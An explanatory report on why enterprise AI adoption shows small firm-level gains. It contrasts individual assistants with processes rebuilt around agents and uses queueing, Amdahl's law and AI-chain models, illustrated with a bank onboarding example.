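# Why enterprise AI adoption lags: individual assistants compared with processes rebuilt around agents

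## Individual assistants and rebuilt processes: what the terms mean

Enterprise AI adoption means that firms and other organisations use artificial intelligence in their own daily work. Most began with assistants, which are chatbots and similar tools built on large language models that employees open for help with an email, a summary or a spreadsheet. The tools spread fast and most users think well of them, but their effect on company results is harder to detect. In a 2026 survey by Glean, which sells workplace AI software, 87% of digital workers used AI at work and 75% said it made them more productive, but only 13% said their organisation performed significantly better as a result. At a dinner of human-resources executives that Peck described in *AI's anti-change agents* (2026), one participant had inherited a $10 million AI bill without a clear explanation of the value it had created.

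Other guests at that dinner thought entire workflows might need to be redesigned, and this has become the common explanation. Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan of MIT's business school argue in MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation* that firms should reorganise whole workflows around what newer AI systems can do, since these can now execute a workflow and not just help with a task. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Anthropic's own model, Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. None of this tests the explanation, since the interviewees had no comparison group and other explanations fit the same facts. Workers may overstate the time they save, spend it checking the AI's output, or keep it for themselves, or firms may simply need longer.

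Part of the difficulty is that "adoption" covers both an analyst asking a chatbot to shorten a paragraph and a bank using software to move a client's file through six departments.

### Two example processes

A bank that takes on a company as a client has to establish who owns it, whether the law allows the bank to serve those owners, and how much risk they bring. Banks divide up this work differently, and the eight steps below are one plausible version.

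| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect documents | Ask the client for registration papers, accounts and a list of directors | Client manager |
| Extract ownership data | Work out who ultimately owns the company, often through other companies | Onboarding analyst |
| Screen names | Compare owners and directors with sanctions lists and other watchlists | Onboarding analyst |
| Resolve matches | Decide whether each match is the same person or a namesake | Financial-crime specialist |
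| Write the risk assessment | Set out the client's risks and propose a rating | Onboarding analyst |
| Compliance review | Accept the file, reject it or send it back | Compliance officer |
| Legal agreement | Draft and agree the contract | Lawyer |
| Account set-up | Open the accounts in the bank's systems | Operations staff |

In an invented example, one such file takes 20 hours of staff time, and the account opens 30 working days after the first request for documents. If staff work eight hours a day and no two steps overlap, the work takes 2.5 days. The file spends the other 27.5 days waiting for the client to find a missing certificate, for a reviewer to get to it, or for a lawyer who is busy with another matter.

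The other example is an investment firm's review of a proposed deal. Staff gather the documents, extract the terms, compare them with the firm's standards, build the financial case and write a memo for the committee that decides. In onboarding, rules settle most of the answers and the files are similar, so the bank has clearly gained if AI halves the time to open an account and errors do not rise. If AI halves the time to a committee decision, the firm would still want to know whether the committee's judgement is as good as it was before, which may not be clear for years.

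### Steps, agents and redesign

A *step* is the smallest unit of work in a process. A person can do it, AI can do it, or AI can do it with a person checking. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) build their economic model of automation in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* on the same unit and call these three possibilities manual, automated and augmented. A *process* (many authors write "workflow") is the ordered set of steps, usually across several people or departments, that produces one finished result, such as an onboarded client.

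A *handoff* is the passing of unfinished work from one person, department or system to another. The file in the table above changes hands six times. Demirer and colleagues place a handoff at every boundary between two jobs and treat it as a cost of dividing work. The definition used here is wider because it also includes transfers between programs, such as when an analyst retypes the owners' names into a screening program.

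An *assistant* is an AI tool that one employee uses, when they choose, for parts of their own job. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out several steps by itself, using software tools and data. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, notes that "agent" has no agreed definition, but agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence over multiple steps towards a goal that a user has set. IMDA separates what an agent is able to do, which depends on its tools and permissions, from how freely it decides, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. For example, one onboarding agent might have permission to change client records but follow a fixed procedure, while another might choose how to work through the documents but be unable to change anything.

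Products do not fit neatly into the two kinds either. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) treat OpenAI's ChatGPT as conversational and its Codex as agentic, but caution that the division is not absolute. In the week before June 11, 2026, 60.3% of turns in Codex called on at least one external tool, such as a web search or a program, compared with 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT. They acknowledge that tool use is a rough proxy for agency, but the overlap is large enough that a product's name is a poor guide to which kind it is. A product can also meet both definitions, since "assistant" describes whose tool it is and "agent" describes what it does.

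*Individual deployment* means giving employees assistants without changing the process, roles or handoffs. It seems to be the more common choice. In a poll by the consultancy Deloitte, 48% of respondents said their organisation had introduced AI without redesigning the surrounding workflows or roles, while 12% reported redesign at scale. *Process redesign* means changing which steps exist, their order, and who or what does them, so that AI can complete the work. Johnston and colleagues cite the historical parallel economists usually draw, the electrification of factories. Early electrified factories replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the old floor plan. The larger gains came when owners rearranged the floor around small motors, which took decades.

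Demirer and colleagues make a similar distinction between a short run, in which a firm chooses where to use AI but takes its jobs as given, and a long run, in which it can also redefine those jobs. The long run only partly matches process redesign, because their model holds the set of steps fixed in both. The model would leave out, for example, a bank that stopped writing separate risk assessments because its compliance officers could read the underlying data directly.

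A *central agent system* consists of agents that are run by the firm, rather than by one employee, and that work on shared cases across departments. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* draws a different distinction, between a single AI agent and "agentic AI", meaning several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods. The definition here does not depend on the number of agents. A single agent that followed a client's file from the client manager to account set-up would count as central, but five agents that one analyst runs in parallel on her own work would not. In the week that Johnston and colleagues studied, 28.6% of the OpenAI staff who used Codex had five or more agents running at once at some point. Agents that handle many steps also do not necessarily cross departments. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, a vendor's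 survey, 57% of organisations used agents for multi-stage workflows but only 16% for processes that spanned functions or teams.

Redesigning a process is also distinct from adding agents to it. A bank can merge two approvals without any AI, and it can add agents that follow the old sequence of steps. If it removes a redundant approval in the same month that it introduces agents, onboarding will speed up, but some of that improvement would have happened without the agents. Few company accounts of "AI transformation" make it easy to tell how much.

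### Where a gain can appear

A gain from AI can appear at four levels, and each calls for its own measurements.

| Level | What to measure | In the onboarding example |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Time and errors per step, including time spent checking | Hours to extract the ownership data for one client |
| Worker | Hours saved, or output per person | Files that one analyst completes in a week |
| Process | Elapsed time, total staff hours, cost and rework per finished case | Working days from first request to open account |
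| Firm | Revenue per employee, costs, profit margin | Profit on the bank's corporate clients |

*Rework* is work that returns for correction because an error passed an earlier check. It is the easiest item in the table to overlook, because it often occurs in a different department from the one that saved the time.

Estimates of how much time AI saves a worker depend on whether they subtract the time spent managing it. Glean's respondents said automation saved them about 11 hours a week, but they also reported spending 6.4 hours a week giving the AI context, checking its output and fixing its mistakes. Unless they had already subtracted those hours, the net saving is less than half the reported figure. For output per person, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company produced more code per person and closed more sales per sales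 representative as its use of agents spread. They also estimated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. More code per person is a real change in a worker's output, but it doesn't measure finished products, and someone has to review the code.

Measuring a whole process includes the time tasks spend waiting as well as the time people spend working on them. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical model of tasks that queue for human attention, separates the two. Studies of AI at work usually report averages of working time, such as tasks per hour. In the model, average working time can fall while the wait grows, if enough faulty AI output slips through review and comes back as rework. Conversely, an agent that reminds clients about missing papers every morning might save the staff hardly any hours but still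 take days off the elapsed time.

Most organisations track usage logs, investment, productivity changes and headcount, according to *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026). These measures capture the scale of adoption and its aggregate outcomes, but not how the work itself has changed. Wu and colleagues want firms to record what the agents may decide or execute, where people review or override them, and what happens to unfamiliar cases and failures. They worry that an apparent gain may be work shifted to somebody else. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article about the Anthropic interviews, describes such a case, in which heavy users of Claude had started sending seven-page AI-written instructions to their IT teams. This raised the senders' productivity but gave the IT teams more to read.

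A real improvement in one process may not raise a firm's profits. A bank that onboards clients in 15 days instead of 30 makes more money only if it wins or keeps clients as a result, starts charging them sooner, or spends less on staff. Onboarding is also only one of hundreds of processes, so the gain may be too small to show in the bank's overall profit margin. Flat margins are therefore weak evidence that AI has done nothing for a particular process. User satisfaction is also weak evidence that AI has helped the firm as a whole.

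### Three mixed cases

Real deployments often fall between the definitions. An onboarding analyst might build a private agent that extracts the ownership data, screens the names and drafts the risk assessment. The tool is an agent, but the deployment is individual because the matches still go to the financial-crime specialist, the file still joins the compliance queue, and the bank may not know that the agent exists. The analyst gets the benefit and decides whether to share it. In interviews retold by Huxiu, one executive found that employees would not disclose that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. Deloitte's *Are organizations ready for personalized AI agents in the workplace?* raises questions for employers about security, trust, intellectual property and control.

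The analyst could share what she has built. Codex lets users package instructions and tool connections as "skills" that colleagues can reuse. Johnston and colleagues found that 30.4% of Codex's active organisational users used at least one skill in a week of June 2026, although that figure includes skills that OpenAI supplies. Sharing spreads a good method, but the process has not changed as long as each colleague chooses when to use the skill and applies it to their own files.

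Suppose the investment firm runs a shared agent that only extracts the terms from the documents of every proposed deal. The agent opens each contract, finds the clauses and fills in a table, so whether it carries out "several steps" depends on how finely one divides the process. This is not individual deployment, because the firm runs the agent and it works on shared cases. However, it crosses no departmental boundary, and every other step stays where it was. Deloitte calls this kind of change layering and places it before process redesign, which is followed by coordination across functions. The place to look for the agent's gain is the extraction step. Whether deals also reach a decision sooner depends on what held them up before, and they may well not if the committee meets once a month.

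The last case is an assistant that helps to write ordinary software. A client manager with no training in programming asks a chatbot for a small program that checks whether a client has sent all the required papers, and the bank then runs it on every file. Huxiu's article gives real examples of the first part, in which a non-programmer makes the software: a former airport operations manager built a vehicle-tracking program, and a quality inspector at a chemical plant built one to monitor filtration rates. Usage records would show only a few evenings with an assistant, yet for everyone at the bank, a program with fixed rules and no AI in it now does a step that a person used to do. The bank has used AI to redesign a small part of its process, but it has not built that part around AI, and somebody must now maintain the program. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a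 recruitment dashboard this way but dropped the plan after working out what it would take.

This case fits poorly with the strict form of the common explanation, that gains come only from processes rebuilt around agents. An individual tool led to a lasting change in a shared process, and no agent was involved.

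## Why faster steps need not make a faster process

Suppose the onboarding analyst's three steps (extracting the ownership data, screening the names and writing the risk assessment) take four hours each. An assistant that halves the time for the first and last steps saves four of the file's 20 staff hours, or 20%. That is half a working day, so the account opens after 29.5 days instead of 30, and the client is unlikely to notice.

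Both results follow from one formula. Let p be the share of the total time that the accelerated steps used to take, and s the number of times faster they become. Then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the denominator, 1 − p is the share of the original time that AI does not affect, and p/s is what remains of the share it speeds up. For staff time, p is 8/20 and s is 2, which gives a speed-up of 1.25. For elapsed time, the same eight hours are one day in 30, so p is 1/30 and the speed-up is only 1.017. A better assistant would hardly change the speed-up in elapsed time, because it cannot exceed 1/(1 − p) however large s becomes. If AI did both steps instantly, the account would still take 29 days to open.

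Amdahl's law, a formula known to computer engineers, comes from a 1967 argument about how much a program gains from extra processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people who work with AI agents. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI in hardware design, gives the example of a tool that makes one-fifth of the work 20 times faster. The whole job then goes 1.235 times faster. Even if that fifth took no time at all, the figure would be only 1.25.

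The onboarding figures are invented, but real processes can spend an even larger share of their time waiting. Hammer (1990), in *Reengineering Work*, reports an insurer's estimate that an application spent 22 days in process while staff worked on it for 17 minutes. A writing assistant could have done little to shorten that wait. apenwarr (2026), in *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower*, gives a rule of thumb from the software industry that each layer of approval multiplies elapsed time by ten. A bug fix that takes 30 minutes to write then takes five hours to get through review. If AI writes the fix in three minutes and review takes as long as before, the total falls from 330 minutes to 303. The factor of ten is one executive's impression, and he knows of no theory that explains it.

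In Hammer's main insurance example, an application at Mutual Benefit Life passed through up to 30 steps, five departments and 19 people, and typically took five to 25 days. The company then gave each application to a single case manager, with software that provided the necessary data and expertise. Average turnaround fell to between two and five days. Hammer was a consultant on such redesigns and chose cases that had gone well, so the example shows that a redesign can have this effect but is little evidence of how often one does.

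The formula assumes that steps happen one after another. If the bank's lawyer drafts the contract while the analyst writes the risk assessment, and the lawyer takes longer, speeding up the analyst's work does not bring the opening date forward. The formula also assumes that nobody does anything useful with the hours saved.

### What the analyst does with the saved hours

In some work, a single bad step ruins the result. A risk assessment based on the wrong owners is worthless, even if the reasoning is good. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this kind of production in 1993 and named the model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The model multiplies the qualities of the steps, so three steps at 0.9 each give a result of 0.73. If one of them drops to 0.5, the result is 0.41.

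Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, aleximas gives the algebra. With h hours and n tasks, each task gets h/n hours. If machines take over k tasks, each remaining task gets h/(n − k) hours.

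The analyst has 12 hours for three tasks and spends four on each. If AI extracts the ownership data, the analyst can spend six hours each on screening and writing. In the simplest version of the model, quality is proportional to time, so both tasks are done 1.5 times as well. Together, those gains would multiply the quality of the file by 2.25 if the extraction were as good as before. The file still improves as long as the AI's extraction is more than about 44% as good as the analyst's (1 divided by 2.25).

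That threshold looks too generous to the AI, and it depends on the assumption about how time affects quality. If quality grows only with the square root of the hours spent, the AI has to be 67% as good as the analyst. If four hours is already enough to do each task properly, extra time adds nothing and the AI has to be just as good as the analyst.

This mechanism partly favours individual tools, because the analyst can spend longer on the risk assessment without anyone's permission or any change to a handoff. Gans gives similar examples in *The Last Ten Per Cent*: a manager who spends less time on scheduling and more on a difficult negotiation, and a lawyer who uses the hours saved on document review for strategy. For the investment firm's deal review, where the quality of the judgement matters more than how soon it is made, this could be the largest gain AI offers. The analyst in the example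 still spends 12 hours on the file, so the bank would see any benefit in fewer files sent back and fewer bad clients accepted, rather than in speed.

The support is only partial, because the freed time stays with the person whose task got faster. If the compliance officer is short of time, the analyst's spare hours don't relieve that shortage, although a better file may be quicker to review. The analyst may also use the hours for personal time, as the employees with dogs to walk did.

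Firms also have reasons to automate several tasks together. Since the qualities of tasks multiply, automating one changes the value of automating the next, and Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may need to adopt automation in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly. Demirer and colleagues reach a related result through AI chains, runs of consecutive steps in which a person checks only the last output. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, starts from the fact that doing one task can make a worker better at related ones. An analyst who has traced a company's owners herself knows where the company looks odd. If AI traces them, she may redo some of the work to write a sensible assessment. In the paper's model, automating the first few tasks of a closely linked group adds little or nothing to output, while automating the rest adds more.

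Which effect is larger probably depends on the job. Scheduling teaches a manager little that helps in a negotiation, but gathering ownership data and assessing risk are closely related.

### Waiting for a busy person

Amdahl's law treats waiting as a fixed block of time. In practice, a file often waits because the person who must deal with it is busy with other files, so an assistant that makes this person faster could also shorten the wait. Bartolucci and Vivo work out when this happens.

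In their model, tasks arrive at random times and a single team deals with them one by one. When the team uses AI, a draft appears at almost no human cost and a person spends some time checking it. Most drafts are then finished. In a few, the check misses an error, and the task later takes up the same team's time again as rework. The average time that a task waits before anybody starts on it is

W = λq / (2C(C − λm))

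- λ (lambda) is the average number of tasks that arrive per hour.
- m is the average number of hours of human attention that a task needs, including any rework.
- q is the average of the square of those hours, which statisticians call the second moment.
- C is the team's capacity, in hours of attention per hour. For one person who does nothing else, it is 1.

The formula dates from around 1930 and is not specific to AI. The work arriving each hour is λm, so C − λm is the team's spare capacity, and the wait grows without limit as this approaches zero. Task length is squared because a new arrival is more likely to find the team in the middle of a long task than a short one, and then has longer to wait for it to end. One eight-hour task therefore adds eight times as much to q as eight one-hour tasks, although the amount of work is the same.

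For example, when the financial-crime specialist resolves the watchlist matches by hand, she needs 45 minutes for 80% of them and two hours for the rest. Her mean time per match is 1 hour, and the second moment of that time is 0.8 × 0.75² + 0.2 × 2² = 1.25 hours².

With AI, she spends 0.3 hours (18 minutes) checking each proposed decision. In one case in 20, she misses an error that later takes eight hours to fix. The mean time per case is now 0.3 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.7 hours, 30% less than before. The second moment is 0.95 × 0.3² + 0.05 × 8.3² = 3.53, nearly three times what it was.

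| Matches arriving per hour | Average wait, by hand | Average wait, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 0.86 | 3.8 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 0.95 | 11.9 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 1.1 | Grows without limit | 8.4 hours |

At 0.5 matches an hour, the specialist working by hand is free half the time. AI raises her spare capacity only from 0.5 to 0.65, which shortens waits less than the occasional lost day lengthens them, so the average match waits more than twice as long even though it takes less work. At 0.95 an hour, AI raises her spare capacity almost sevenfold, from 0.05 to 0.335. The lost days still happen, but they add less waiting than the extra capacity removes. The two effects balance at about 0.86 matches an hour. In Bartolucci and Vivo's own example, which has a smaller saving and milder rework, they balance at 0.76.

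When 1.1 matches arrive each hour, the specialist cannot keep up by hand, and her backlog grows while work arrives at that rate. She can keep up if she uses AI for at least 30% of the matches, but only if checking and expected rework together take less of her time than doing the task by hand. If errors escaped in one case in ten instead of one in 20, checking and rework would average 1.1 hours per match, and AI would add to the backlog however quickly it produced its drafts.

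None of this depends on whether the specialist opens an assistant herself or the bank runs an agent that prepares every match for her. In this model, the benefit comes from putting AI where people are overloaded, which a firm can do without redesigning anything. If a firm gives everyone the same assistant, much of the AI will go to steps with little waiting to remove.

### Why overloaded reviewers check less

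So far the specialist has checked every draft for 18 minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo also let the reviewer decide how long to spend. She glances at a draft and estimates the probability π that it contains an error. An error that escapes causes a loss K. Checking for r hours multiplies the chance of an escape by e^(−κr), where κ (kappa) measures how good she is at finding errors. She is therefore most likely to find an error in the first minutes. Each hour of checking adds a loss θ (theta) because it delays everything else in her queue. She chooses r to minimize the total loss, θr + Kπe^(−κr).

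The solution is to check a draft only if π is greater than θ/(κK). Below that threshold, even the first minute of checking causes more harm through delay than it is expected to prevent by catching errors. When the queue grows, θ and the threshold rise, so she lets more drafts through unread and spends less time on those she reads.

In one numerical example, tasks arrive at the same rate but a larger share of the drafts becomes risky. Risky drafts need more checking, which lengthens the queue and makes the reviewer's time scarcer. So as the drafts get worse, the chance of error above which one gets checked rises from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong would have been checked before but now is not.

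The reviewer here is limiting her checking to minimise the combined harm from errors and delay. Researchers often attribute careless checking to complacency, a tendency to trust the machine, but she is not being careless. Telling her to be more careful doesn't change how much harm an error or a delay causes. This argument assumes that she counts the full harm of an error. If the harm falls on another department, she has reason to check even less.

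### How well the assumptions hold

Software development is a good place to test these ideas because colleagues normally review each change before merging it into the product, and the system records when the change arrived and what happened to it. Programmers call these submitted changes "pull requests".

Fixed demand is the assumption that fails most clearly there. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. In the tenth month, output per person was nearly double. The load on each reviewer also doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the exact effect of AI on output is uncertain, but reviewers were clearly under more pressure.

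If the specialist's arrivals doubled from 0.5 to 1 an hour when AI was introduced, the average wait would rise from 0.6 hours to 5.9. She would also decide twice as many matches, more than she could have sustained by hand. Whether that is a bad outcome depends on what the extra work is worth. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites the standard reply to Amdahl's law, which is that people can use the extra speed to take on more work in the same time.

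*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites similar results from a wider group of companies, using data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a firm that sells software for tracking developers' work. The median time in review rose by 441.5% between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, and the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%. The model would predict longer waits and less thorough checks, but a higher volume of changes could cause both without any time-consuming rework. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also found a heavier review burden and less thorough reviews at a large multinational.

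Agents' changes can merge faster than human ones even when AI makes every change wait longer. In the public projects that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined, agents' changes had a shorter median time to merge than human ones in every month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that changes from all five agents it studied merged faster on average, possibly because they were smaller and more focused, though four of the five drew more comments than people did. Both studies compare AI and human changes that compete for the same reviewers, so the comparison could miss a delay that affects both, such as one caused by AI doubling the number of changes. Agents' changes were also less likely to be reviewed at all, which would help them merge faster.

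A programmer can always use a faster tool to write more code, but a faster tool doesn't bring an onboarding analyst more clients, so the number of files reaching the compliance officer would stay about the same. Each file could get longer, however, as happened with the instructions for the IT teams, who received seven pages written by AI. That would raise m instead of λ.

The model also has only one queue, while the bank has several. With several queues, the output of the whole process is limited by the bottleneck, the step whose capacity holds back the rest. If compliance can review ten files a week and more than ten are waiting to go through the process, faster analysts only change where the files pile up. Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge that AI may relieve junior staff and overload the senior people who check their work. Some of the 27.5 days are also spent waiting for the client to find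 a certificate, rather than for staff to become available.

Real work also tends to arrive in bursts, such as at the end of a quarter. Bartolucci and Vivo expect bursts to make AI's effect on waiting worse, but their approximation for bursty work suggests the opposite in the specialist's case. If the gaps between arrivals vary twice as much as under random arrivals, the average wait at 0.5 matches an hour is about 2.1 hours by hand and 1.9 with AI. Bursts lengthen the wait in both cases, but they clear sooner when the typical task is short.

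The result depends most on the assumption that AI's errors are rare, slow to fix and found late. If 40% of the drafts instead needed one extra hour of correction, the mean would still be 0.7 hours, but at 0.5 matches an hour the wait would fall to 0.3 hours, half of what it is by hand. AI would also shorten the wait, even for the specialist with time to spare, if the slow-to-fix errors escaped in fewer than about 2.6% of cases instead of 5%. Better models could therefore reverse the result without any change in the process.

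He and colleagues found that the rates of reversed changes and later fixes at the company stayed flat, despite less human review. Automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or some errors may take longer to surface than the study lasted. With twice as many changes, a flat rate also means twice as many reversals to deal with.

A firm cannot tell from its AI's success rate whether the whole process is faster. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that the success rate on routine cases does not show whether the remaining cases take longer than average. If 95% of matches go well, that rate is the same whether the other 5% take an hour each or a day each.

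Finally, the specialist's matches differ, but the model treats all tasks as alike. Under that assumption, using AI for either everything or nothing gives the shortest wait. If all the escaped errors fall among the two-hour matches, and the bank can recognise these in advance, she can do them by hand and use AI for the rest. At 0.5 matches an hour, the average wait is then about 0.3 hours, compared with 0.6 by hand and 1.4 with AI on everything. Sorting the matches first is a small change to the process that the specialist could make on her own.

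## Why AI gains more from a run of steps than from scattered ones

In the examples so far, a person checked every piece of work that AI produced. A firm can also save human time by letting AI carry out several steps in a row and having a person check only the last output. Demirer and colleagues built their model of AI chains to work out when this is worthwhile.

### What a chain costs

In the model, a *manual* step takes a person M minutes. In an *augmented* step, AI does the work, and a person spends A minutes per attempt instructing it and checking the result. AI succeeds with probability q, and the person retries until it does. That takes 1/q attempts on average, so the step takes an average of A/q minutes of the person's time. In an *automated* step, AI does the work and nobody checks that step's result, so it takes no human time. Automated steps occur only in a chain that ends with an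 augmented step, because somebody has to check the final output.

A chain succeeds only if every step in it does. If the steps fail independently of each other, the chance of success is the product of their probabilities, and

expected cost of a chain = A of the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Adding a step to a chain therefore adds no checking time per attempt, but it makes each attempt more likely to fail. The paper's main example has three steps:

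| Step | By hand (M) | Checking one attempt (A) | Chance of success (q) | Cost with AI alone (A/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If each step goes to AI only when that saves the worker time on that step, she does the first two and AI does the third, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three in a row and she checks only the final result, she spends an average of 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. About three attempts in four fail, so she checks 3.9 times on average, but each check takes only four minutes, and she no longer spends 25 minutes on the first step.

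AI does the second step here, even though it is bad at it, only because that step connects the first step to a quick check. If a person did the second step, the chain would break and the first step would need its own 25-minute check. Chaining only the second and third steps would take 14.8 minutes, compared with 10.4 for doing them separately.

The example relies on the first step taking much longer to check directly (25 minutes) than a result that depends on it (four minutes). This is true of some work, such as programming, where a programmer can often see whether a finished program runs without reading every line. But in a risk assessment, a wrong owner may look plausible until somebody goes back to the registration papers. If the final check took more than about ten minutes, the three-step chain would take longer than doing the steps separately.

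### Why the order of the steps matters

Demirer and colleagues' next example has two steps that are hard for AI and two that are easier. Each hard step has the same times and success rate as the second step above. Each easier step takes eight minutes to do by hand or six to check AI's work, and AI succeeds 70% of the time. Giving AI just one of these steps would take longer than doing that step by hand. A hard step would take an average of 11.7 minutes instead of six, and an easier one 8.6 instead of eight.

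If easier and hard steps alternate, any chain has to include a hard step. The quickest such chain, an easier step followed by a hard one, takes 3.5/(0.7 × 0.3) = 16.7 minutes, but a person can do both in 14, so the firm uses no AI and the process takes 28 minutes. With the same steps and the same AI, but the two easier steps next to each other, a chain of those two takes 6/(0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes instead of 16, and the total falls to about 24.2.

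This gives firms a reason to reorder steps, but they can do so only where one step doesn't need another's result. A bank cannot screen the owners' names before it knows who they are. In onboarding, the financial-crime specialist's decision on the matches comes between the analyst's first two steps and her risk assessment. The analyst can use her own agent to chain the first two steps without anyone's permission. Extending the chain to the risk assessment would mean including the specialist's decision, which she has no authority to hand to an agent.

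### Why better AI can change little at first

In a third example, a process has one hard step and one easy step, with the same times as the second and third steps in the table above. AI's general quality, α, rises from 0 to 1. AI's chance of success is α on the easy step and α¹¹ on the hard one. When α is 0.9, the chance is 0.9 on the easy step and about 0.3 on the hard one.

| AI quality (α) | Cheapest arrangement | Human time |
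|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Both steps by hand | 14.0 |
| 0.6 | AI does the easy step, with a check | 12.7 |
| 0.8 | AI does the easy step, with a check | 11.0 |
| 0.9 | AI does the easy step, with a check | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | AI does both steps, with one check at the end | 7.4 |
| 1 | AI does both steps, with one check at the end | 4.0 |

Below 0.5, better AI makes no difference because the firm doesn't use it. Above that, each improvement saves a little less time than the one before, until at about 0.92 the chain becomes the fastest arrangement. The rise from 0.9 to 0.95 then saves more than five times as much time as the rise from 0.8 to 0.9. If the firm kept its old arrangement, the same rise would cut its time only from 10.4 minutes to 10.2. Demirer and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the productivity J-curve, the slow start earlier technologies had before firms reorganised around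 them.

In the model, gradual progress in AI is enough to push a process past the threshold at which a different arrangement suddenly becomes worthwhile. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and found that AI mostly improves gradually and across many tasks at once. A large firm's total savings should rise more smoothly than the savings in any one process, because its hundreds of processes have different thresholds.

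To find the best arrangement, a firm needs to know the times and success rates for each step. A computer can then quickly search every possible set of chains. Few firms are likely to have measured these times and rates.

### Chains that cross jobs and departments

In the long-run version of the model, where the firm can also redefine jobs, a worker's wage rises with the range of skills the job needs. The firm pays that wage for every minute, including those that need little skill. By making jobs narrower, the firm can avoid paying for skills a worker isn't using, but each new boundary between jobs adds a handoff.

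For example, suppose three tasks need 3, 1 and 2 units of skill and take 1, 2 and 2 units of time. If handoffs were free, three specialists would cost 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 9, and one person doing everything would cost (3 + 1 + 2) × (1 + 2 + 2) = 30. If the handoff after the first task takes 3 units of time and the one after the second takes 0.5, three specialists cost 18.5, and the cheapest design, at 18, gives the first two tasks to one person. AI reduces the skill and time that tasks need, which makes broad jobs cheaper, but it can also write handoff notes, which makes narrow jobs cheaper. The model does not predict which effect is larger.

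A firm may also lose little at first by keeping its old job descriptions. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) presents another formal model, in which the saving from adjusting job boundaries is "second order" as long as the number of jobs stays the same. This means that if the technology changes half as much, moving the boundaries saves only about a quarter as much. Abrupt reorganisation comes when the number of jobs changes, or when standardised machine interfaces let a firm split a job in two.

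Departments also depend on each other's decisions. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) models AI as a tool for prediction. Better predictions let a department fit its decisions to each case. Its decisions then vary more, which causes problems for departments whose decisions have to match.

Suppose a bank's compliance department gives all small importers the same risk rating, and its lawyers use one standard contract for them. AI lets compliance rate each importer separately. If the lawyers keep the standard contract, compliance can adopt AI without involving them, but the contracts won't reflect the better ratings. To match each contract to the importer's risk, the lawyers need to see the rating in time to use it.

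The first arrangement is modular: each department can decide independently. Agrawal and colleagues find that modularity makes AI easier to adopt but sacrifices synergies between decisions. Where an organisation can coordinate its decisions, AI adoption instead benefits from departments that depend on each other. A central agent system might provide that coordination, but so might a shared database or a weekly meeting. A firm without such a mechanism may do better to start with tools for separate departments.

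### What the data show

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions on two collections of processes. The first was O\*NET, a US government database that lists about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. Human raters had already judged which of these tasks AI could speed up by at least half, and Anthropic had matched millions of conversations with Claude to the tasks to show which ones people used it for. O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to order them.

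The second collection came from APQC, an organisation whose members document how firms carry out processes such as procurement and order management. The collection has 13,482 steps in 525 groups, in the order that practitioners recorded. It has no data on AI, so the researchers gave each step the labels of the most similar O\*NET task. Many steps had no good match, and only 4% got a label showing AI use, compared with 13% in O\*NET.

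The first prediction was that steps done with AI would come in runs. In both collections, these steps clustered together more than they did when the researchers shuffled the order at random. But the runs averaged only 1.45 steps in O\*NET and 1.16 in the APQC processes, so most "chains" were a single step.

The second prediction was that people would be more likely to use AI for a step if they also used it for the step before or after. The researchers tested this only in O\*NET, by comparing similar tasks in different occupations. AI was about 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one before or after. When they compared only tasks within the same family of occupations, or the same type of activity, the difference fell to between four and six points. In these narrower comparisons, AI use two steps away made no clear difference.

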